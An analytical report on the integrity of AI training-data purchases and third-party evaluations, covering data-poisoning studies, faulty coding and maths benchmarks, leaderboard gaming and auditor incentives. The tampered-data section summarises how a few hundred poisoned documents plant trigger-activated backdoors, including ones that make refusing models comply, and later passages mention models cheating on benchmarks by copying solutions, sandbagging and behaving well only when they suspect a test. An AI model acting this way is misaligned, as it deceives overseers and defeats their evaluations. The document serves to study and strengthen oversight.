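A buyer can also ignore the raters and measure how their data affects a model. The buyer makes two copies of a small model, trains one with the vendor's sample and the other without it, and tests both on questions that neither has seen. If the first copy misbehaves less often, the data probably helped. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marketplace that would do this routinely, ranking data sources by their estimated benefit to the buyer's full-sized model.

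This test would catch some habits that raters share, which measuring their agreement would miss. If all the raters preferred long answers, the copy trained on their data would write longer ones, and the buyer would notice if it was measuring length. But the buyer should use different judges for the test. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it, because the results would show only that the model had learned to please them.

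Small tests are noisy. If misbehaviour falls from 20% to 15% on 400 test questions, the difference could be luck, and a second training run might give a different result. Results from small models also may not predict how large ones behave. Jia and colleagues cite research in which small models did predict large ones, but they list it as an open problem whether this holds for other kinds of data and for complex tasks such as reinforcement learning, which makes up much of alignment training. They had not built their marketplace when they wrote, so they have no results of their own.

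Arrow's paradox also applies here, because a buyer that trains on a sample has already used it. The vendor could give its data and the buyer its model to a neutral tester that reports only the scores. But both would have to trust the tester with valuable secrets, and the scores would cover only the behaviour someone had thought to measure.

### Tampered data

All these checks are meant to find poor work and are much less likely to find deliberate sabotage. A supplier of training data could plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The rest of the supplier's work can be flawless, and ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

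Researchers used to assume that a saboteur would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed different numbers of tampered documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

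The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Extra clean text did not dilute the attack. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

A second set of experiments is more directly relevant to alignment data. Souly and colleagues took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them further on data that included tampered examples, which taught the models to comply when a trigger was present. They used an open model from Meta and, through OpenAI's public training service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Again, the number of tampered examples mattered far more than their share of the data. With the Meta model, this remained true when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests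 when the trigger was absent.

These experiments don't show that anyone could sabotage a commercial model this way. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive developers' later safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. The behaviours tested were also simple. The researchers note that a saboteur might get hired as a contractor, but that there is less research on how practical this would be than on tampering with public web pages.

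Still, buying only a small part of its data from each supplier doesn't necessarily make a developer safe. If each supplier has a 1% chance of employing a competent saboteur, a developer with 20 suppliers has an 18% chance of buying from at least one that does. Having several suppliers lets the developer compare their work and replace a bad one. Using a single large vendor, which may have hundreds of thousands of raters, doesn't remove the risk of sabotage either.

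Spot checks offer little protection against tampering. Suppose 250 items in an order of a million have been altered to plant a backdoor. A reviewer who reads 1,000 items chosen at random has a 78% chance of seeing none of the altered ones, and might not recognise one anyway. If the buyer trains a small model on 1% of the order as a test, that sample would contain only two or three altered items, probably too few for the model to learn the backdoor.

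Limiting how many items one person can contribute should work better, because a saboteur would then need accomplices or false identities. But this conflicts with the usual way of getting good data, which is to find a few excellent raters and give them as much work as they will take. A developer could keep those raters and vet them as thoroughly as it would employees with access to sensitive systems.

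### Records and prices

If a developer discovers a saboteur, it needs to know which items that person produced. A useful provenance record would give each rater a code and show who made each item, when, under which version of the instructions and with what help from AI. The developer could then delete that person's work and retrain the model. It could also notice if quality fell after the instructions changed.

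Such records are easy to lose. Jia and colleagues explain that copies of a dataset often lack information about how it was collected and on what terms. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information, and more than half of the licences given were wrong. Most of those weren't alignment datasets, and a licence is different from a record of who rated what, but people who lose track of the licence probably haven't kept careful notes on the raters. Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their raters' identities secret, because a developer that knew who the best raters were could hire them directly. Vendors can avoid this problem by using codes instead of names, but the developer then has to trust the vendor not to give one person several codes.

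Prices give buyers little guidance about quality. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals, mainly licences for news, pictures, academic work and posts on websites. Only 16 had published amounts, which totalled about $677 million. Only six of the 73 deals shared revenue with the material's creators, and only one of those six had a published figure, of $2,500. Alignment data may be priced differently, and the deals that companies disclose are probably unusual, but a new buyer of either kind of data has few public prices to compare.

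Many of the deals were for a lump sum. The Associated Press, for instance, agreed to a flat fee for two years. A seller that has been paid in full has little financial reason to maintain its records or correct mistakes found later. A developer buying alignment data could hold back part of the payment until it had tested the data, or require the vendor to redo any batch that failed. This is Akerlof's guarantee, and it is cheaper for a good vendor to offer than for a bad one. If batches sell for $100,000 each, a promise to refund failures costs a vendor with a 5% failure rate an average of $5,000 per batch, and a vendor with a 50% failure rate $50,000. The two sides would have to agree on the test in advance, and the guarantee would cover only the faults the test could detect.

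Jia and colleagues would go further and tie the price to how much the data improves a model. When several suppliers contribute, they suggest dividing the money using the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages what each supplier adds across every order in which they could have joined. Suppose either of two datasets would reduce a model's failures by 10 percentage points on its own, but both together would reduce them by only 12. Whichever comes first adds 10 points and the other adds 2, so each supplier gets credit for 6. This is fair to the suppliers, and the buyer can also see that whichever dataset it adds second is worth much less than the first.

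It also gives vendors a reason to raise the score by any means. A vendor that knows the test can supply data resembling the test questions, and the model will do well on them without behaving better elsewhere. Jia and colleagues recognise this danger but don't have a solution. The buyer can reduce it by keeping its test questions secret and replacing them regularly, as with the hidden questions for raters. But the vendor then has to trust the buyer to report accurately the score that determines its pay.

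## Are tests built by outsiders sound and independent?

A useful benchmark marks correct answers as correct and gives no developer an advantage. In 2026, audits of three well-known tests found faults in at least a sixth of the items in one, about 30% in another and 42% in the third. These tests measure programming and mathematics, not conduct, but developers also use such scores to judge how dangerous a model might be. For example, OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards.

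### Faulty items in three popular tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

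That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests failed any repair that lacked a function called "get_annotation". In another, the bug report described one bug, but the tests checked for three.

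The Decoder, a technology news site, wrongly reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them, so faults were bound to be more common there. OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and did not check the other 362 in that audit.

OpenAI recommended that other developers instead use SWE-bench Pro, a harder test made by Scale AI. Over eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken.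 The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

FrontierMath, from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, is a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. In 2024 a second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

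| Test | Auditor | Items examined closely | Items found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had compiled it | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | About 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | OpenAI | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 or 249 |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which wrote it | 350 | 147 |

The auditors all had some stake in the result. OpenAI's models compete on these tests, and The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a test whose answers have leaked can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also reported leaks into its own model, published examples that anyone can check, and later admitted that its replacement was no good. Epoch had an interest in its own test being sound, so its finding of 42% is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

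Outsiders could also check SWE-bench Pro because many of its tasks are public. The day after OpenAI recommended it, a critic who had gone through 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help called it much worse than the benchmark it replaced. The audit was informal, and the critic complained more about lenient tests than OpenAI did, but OpenAI took about five months to reach a similar verdict. Outsiders cannot repeat Epoch's audit in the same way because all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems are secret.

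### Checking a test by sampling

A buyer can learn a good deal about a test without reviewing all of it. Suppose it draws 100 of a test's 731 items at random and experts find 30 of them faulty. The usual 95% interval for the true share is

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

where p is the faulty share of the sample (0.30), n is the sample size (100) and N is the size of the test (731). This gives 30% plus or minus about 8 points, or roughly 22% to 38%. The buyer still doesn't know whether 160 items are faulty or 280, but either number is a good reason not to rely on the test. With only 20 items, six of them faulty, the interval would run from about 10% to 50%.

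The buyer itself has to draw a random sample of items to check. If it checks only items that models fail, it will overcount tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient, because models pass them.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a fault when they see one. FrontierMath's early estimate that 1 in 20 problems were faulty came from a random sample, and the later audit found more than eight times that rate. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because if 42% of problems are faulty, the chance of finding two or fewer in a random 40 is less than one in a million. Epoch had added problems between the two reviews, but the first reviewers probably missed most of the errors. A buyer can test for this by adding deliberately broken items to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

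### What faults do to scores and rankings

If a test item rejects every correct answer, all models lose the point. On a test where 30% of the items are impossible, a model that can solve 90% of sound items will score 63%, and a model that can solve 60% will score 42%. Their ranking stays the same, but both look less capable than they are. Underestimating capability is the more dangerous error in a safety test, because a developer could conclude that a model hasn't reached a worrying level of skill when it has.

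Rankings change when some models can pass the broken items and others can't. Imagine a test of 100 items, 30 of them broken. Model A solves 80% of the sound items and none of the broken ones, so it scores 56. Model B solves 70% of the sound items, worth 49 points, and passes ten broken ones because it saw their answers in training, so it scores 59. B ranks three points ahead of A, even though A is clearly better.

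OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of them could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

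The best score on SWE-bench Pro also looks oddly high. According to OpenAI, the engineers classed 34.1% of tasks as broken, and in 9.4% of tasks the main problem was a test too lenient to catch an incomplete repair. That leaves nearly 25% in which a good repair might fail. If no model could pass those, the maximum score would be about 75%, but the best model got 80.3%. It may have guessed what some of the tests checked for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

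FrontierMath's faults seem to have done less harm to its rankings than to its scores. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the corrected version generally raised scores but left the order of the models much the same. Errors can still help or hurt individual models, especially on a small test. In January 2026 Epoch AI repaired two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models that had solved one of the two problems but were marked wrong by a faulty grading program. Each problem was worth about two percentage points.

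### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, in November 2024, after working with more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. On the same day, people outside Epoch and OpenAI learned that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the benchmark's November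 launch but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

Many of the mathematicians didn't know who was paying. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company had sponsored the work, but Epoch's director later admitted in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that it told only those who asked. Some contributors might have refused to write hard problems for a company that could use them to improve its models. They also had to keep the questions strictly confidential, so they had reason to assume that no developer would see them.

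An Epoch co-founder said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied having used them to guide o3's development. But a developer that can run a test privately every day can keep whichever changes raise the score, even if it never trains on the test. OpenAI's rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. OpenAI also ran the o3 tests itself, on an earlier set of 180 problems. Epoch got different results in its own tests and suggested that the gap might be due to OpenAI using more computing power, better tools or a different set of problems.

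The remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. His objection is sound, because a company with enough money can hire mathematicians to solve the questions or train its model on similar ones. Epoch AI later withheld some questions too. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but could not see the other 20 problems or their solutions.

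Comparing a model's results on the two kinds of problem gives some idea of whether access helped:

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The model did better on held-out problems than on the others in Tier 4 and worse in the easier tiers, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out. These results are decent evidence against large-scale cheating, but they can't rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the 10-point difference there is consistent with anything from no advantage to one of about 25 points.

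Epoch AI changed its rules in June 2025, promising to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders at release. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its clients, including OpenAI for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. These are improvements, but they don't change who owns the original 300 problems.

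### Private practice on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these choices into a rating for each model. This has some appeal as an independent test because no company writes the questions or employs the judges.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, then publish the best version's score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models the site also ranks, so they had a competitive interest in the findings.

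Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each version's measured rating is typically off by 10 points in either direction, the highest-rated of 27 will come out about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would remove that error, but not the advantage a developer can gain by finding out what voters like, such as a chatty tone, and supplying more of it.

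Access to the site's data has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from the Arena can raise a model's performance on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. A gain of that size would take a model from winning 20% of its comparisons to winning about 42%. However, this is the most favourable case, and ArenaHard is separate from the public ranking.

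The operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the charge of inaccuracy, because if every developer tested 27 versions, the contest would be fair but all the scores would still be too high. In practice, a small company can't afford to build 27 versions. Earlier that month, the operators had criticised Meta for not making clear that its high-ranking entry was a customised version of Llama 4, not the version the public could download, and had tightened their rules.

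### Scale AI's two roles

A company that sells training data knows what its customers' models have learned. If it also writes tests, it can favour those customers without meaning to. The main example in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) is Scale AI, which sold data to developers including OpenAI and Cohere while ranking their models on its own private leaderboards. The same experts might write examples for a customer's model and later judge its answers, and they would tend to prefer answers that resemble their own.

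Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both companies then judged the two trained models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that same model 39% of the time. On a chess-style rating scale, GPT-4o rated the model trained on its own answers 7 points higher than the other, and Claude rated the one trained on its own answers 81 points higher.

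The choice of judge can matter a great deal even when nobody cheats. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for a real vendor, because each imaginary company had only one "employee", who wrote all the training data and graded all the tests. A vendor with thousands of raters could assign different people to the two jobs. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings.

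In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first independent evaluator. Four months later Meta made a deal for 49% of the company, and Scale's founder left to run Meta's AI work. Scale was then selling data to several developers and writing tests for all of them, while one of them owned nearly half of it. Even if its staff are honest, it is hard to call Scale a third party.

OpenAI also confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, a process it had started before the deal. In July Scale cut about 14% of its staff. Customers seem to have worried mainly that Meta would learn their secrets, and there was much less discussion of whether Scale's tests could still be fair. That makes commercial sense, because a developer is harmed at once if a rival learns its training plans, while a slightly biased ranking mostly misleads other people.

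People also move between writing tests and selling training material. Tamay Besiroglu, one of FrontierMath's creators, left Epoch with three colleagues to found Mechanize, which sells RL environments. Nothing suggests that they took any test problems with them. Writing a hard test takes much the same skills as writing a good training task, so a strict ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of test writers.

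### Safeguards and what they miss

Held-out sets are the best protection against training on the answers, but an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a model, and the developer could find them in its records. Epoch AI avoided this with one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running it through a different company, which is possible only when the developer has released the model's files.

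Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Anyone could download SWE-bench Pro and report its broken tasks, but most of FrontierMath's errors remained for well over a year, when only Epoch and OpenAI could have checked the full solutions. Test writers who keep their questions secret therefore have a greater duty to pay for checks, ideally by people who didn't help write the test.

The most thorough check is independent re-solving, in which an expert works through an item without seeing the official answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. At eight hours per problem and $100 an hour, checking 100 mathematics problems this way would cost $80,000. Models can do some of it more cheaply. Several models gave the same 12-digit answer to a public FrontierMath problem that had a mistake in its wording, and their answer was correct for the question as written. Models are very unlikely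 to agree on a 12-digit number by chance, so when several give the same answer and it differs from the official one, the test's author should recheck the problem. But models can make the same mistake, and re-solving won't reveal every shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 paper containing much of the work needed to solve it, which the problem's author hadn't known about.

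Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks, since a developer that has trained on last year's questions gains little from them this year. However, the new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or the scores of models tested in different years can't be compared. The evaluator can check this by retesting older models on the new set, as long as their developers still make them available. Rotation doesn't fix faulty questions, because a careless author will make mistakes in the replacements too.

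Disclosing who paid for a test lets readers decide how much to trust it, and would have spared Epoch most of its embarrassment. But a reader who learns that OpenAI funded FrontierMath still can't tell how many points, if any, this added to the scores of OpenAI's models, and so can't correct for it. Details about access are more useful than the funder's name, and Epoch's breakdown of who can see which problems is a good model for other test writers.

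None of these safeguards deals with a model that recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that someone seemed to be testing it. This matters little for a mathematics problem, because knowing that it is an exam doesn't help a model solve it, although the model could deliberately do badly. It matters much more for tests of conduct, where a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get a perfect score even on new, secret, carefully checked questions from an author with no ties to any developer. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or examine a model's internal workings for signs that it suspects a test, but how much a good score shows then depends on how well they have disguised the test.

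## Does payment change what an auditor reports?

Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from one developer, expects to keep the work for another five years, and finds a serious problem. If reporting the problem creates a 40% chance that the developer will drop the auditor, costing it $25 million in future fees, honesty costs it $10 million on average. A false report costs it nothing unless somebody discovers it. If one false report in ten is discovered, an auditor that cares only about money will tell the truth only if getting caught would cost it more than $100 million.

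For any contract, the cost of getting caught has to be larger than

(yearly fee × years remaining × chance of dismissal) / chance of discovery

Treating the whole fee as profit exaggerates the problem. An auditor that keeps a fifth of its fee after paying its staff has $2 million at stake, and a loss of $20 million would be enough to keep it honest. More checking would also reduce the loss needed. If half of all false reports came to light, it would fall from the original $100 million to $20 million, even if the whole fee were profit.

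The loss can be business from other clients instead of a fine. An auditor with four other clients of the same size could lose $100 million of business if a scandal drives them away, which is about enough to deter misreporting. An auditor with only one client has much less to lose.

### Bias without dishonesty

Payment may bias auditors even if they never consciously weigh what they stand to gain. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that unconscious bias is a bigger problem than corruption. Accounting rules leave a lot to judgement, and people tend to find an interpretation more convincing when they stand to gain from it. The paper describes an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large firm judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half had to imagine that the company they were examining had hired them, and half that one of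 its business partners had. The first group were about 30% more likely to decide that the accounts followed the rules, although no real client was involved.

AI evaluation leaves at least as much to judgement as auditing does. If a model's written reasoning mentions hiding something, for example, the evaluator has to decide whether the model was planning to deceive anyone. Heavier penalties would do little about unconscious bias, because people don't fear punishment for a bias they don't know they have. Removing the evaluator's stake in the answer would help more, as would showing the same evidence to someone who has no stake in it.

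### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the best experiment on this question, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They ran it for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, which requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke.

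Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

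The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
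- **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, covering a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The typical visit came ten days after the auditor's.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

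Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particles in smoke, auditors under the old system put only 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers put 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they had been invented to pass without attracting attention.

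| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Nine auditing firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. Auditors are also unlikely to have simply lacked the money to do the work, because the extra income would have helped them at both kinds of plant.

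The plants under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much the readings usually vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The difference in average pollution was also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. Plants had a reason to reduce pollution because the regulator acted on bad readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

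The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the new system introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, but they found some clues. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution, by about 0.26 standard deviations, just as the accuracy payments began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a repeat check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that those reports could be checked too.

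Nothing comparable suggests that central payment works by itself. Duflo and colleagues expected it to fail without random assignment, because plants could still look for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat study is therefore good evidence for a pooled fund that assigns evaluators and rechecks their work, but weak evidence for one that only pays them. It is also better evidence about fraud than about the unconscious bias that worried Bazerman, because an auditor who writes down a reading without taking it does so knowingly.

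### Ratings, factories and Enron

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared their ratings of 797 bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them once it charged borrowers. This doesn't prove that the lower ratings were right, but S&P's ratings rose mainly for weaker borrowers and those likely to pay higher fees, which is hard to explain as an improvement in its analysis.

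The effect of competition on credit ratings also depends on who pays the competing agency. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency that charges borrowers. As Fitch gained business, the two older agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less accurately. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, began rating the same company. These results support using AI evaluators with different funders, and they count against the idea that adding more developer-funded evaluators would make them all report more honestly.

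Western brands that buy from overseas factories often require audits of working conditions, and sometimes the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it also suggests that payment affects what auditors report.

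In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who managed the account depended on it far more than the firm did. Similarly, Anthropic's payments are a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, but that isn't very reassuring, because they matter much more to the people at Faculty, who do the evaluating.

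After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required an audit's lead partner to hand it over after five years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt that rule. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

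### What reputation can do

When a company is in financial trouble, its auditor has to decide whether to warn investors that it may not survive. In *Do Non-audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the consulting fees a client paid its auditor and whether the auditor gave this warning. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a client.

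A scandal in Germany helps separate those two fears, because German law gave auditors a good deal of protection from shareholders' lawsuits. In 2002 it emerged that ComROAD, a technology company audited by KPMG, had invented most of its sales. According to Weber, Willenborg and Zhang's *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (2008), the shares of KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% relative to the market around the main events of the scandal, and more clients than usual left KPMG that year.

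Andersen suffered far more. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found in *Shredded Reputation* that share prices of Andersen's other clients fell after the firm admitted that staff had shredded Enron documents. Later researchers attributed much of the fall to other news in the same few days. Andersen still lost a large number of clients, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and it had stopped auditing public companies by the end of August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had no business left.

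However, reputation only encourages auditors to be honest if the people choosing them want honesty. In Gujarat, plants wanted clean reports, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. Shareholders can lose money when an auditor lies to them, which gives companies some reason to hire a strict one. AI developers are somewhere in between. A demanding evaluator is more useful to a developer that wants to convince sceptical governments and customers than to a developer that only needs to meet a legal requirement.

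### How far this carries over to AI

The random assignment used in Gujarat would be difficult to copy for AI evaluations. The 42 audit firms that took part in the experiment's first year were all qualified to do much the same job. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise, so random assignment might give a test for deception to a group of biologists. A fund or a government could instead choose the evaluator on merit, which would still prevent the developer from picking a lenient one.

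Good evaluators have some protection because they are scarce, and a developer that dismisses one may struggle to replace it. But there are also very few developers, so if an evaluator works with five and one shuts it out, it loses a fifth of its subject matter and whatever it would have learned there.

Repeat checks are also harder for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and repeat the reading with the same kind of equipment, but no instrument can measure whether an evaluator was right to accept a company's argument that its model is safe. If the developer allowed it, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of the model, or reread a sample of the records. That would catch invented results and careless reading, but it could miss an evaluator who had chosen easy tests. If only one false report in fifty were discovered,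 the $100 million in the opening example would become $500 million.

There will also be too few reports to reveal a pattern. Researchers found the clustering below the legal limit in Gujarat because they could compare hundreds of similar readings. Frontier developers release a few major models a year, and each report on them covers different questions.

### The evaluators' own ties

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its work with AI companies. Its income has still grown quickly. CNBC found $13.6 million in total contributions for 2024 in METR's tax filing, and METR reports in *Updates* about $71 million in commitments for six months of 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years.

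METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) names some of the philanthropists behind its first large grant, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR now lists many other supporters, among them the UK AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

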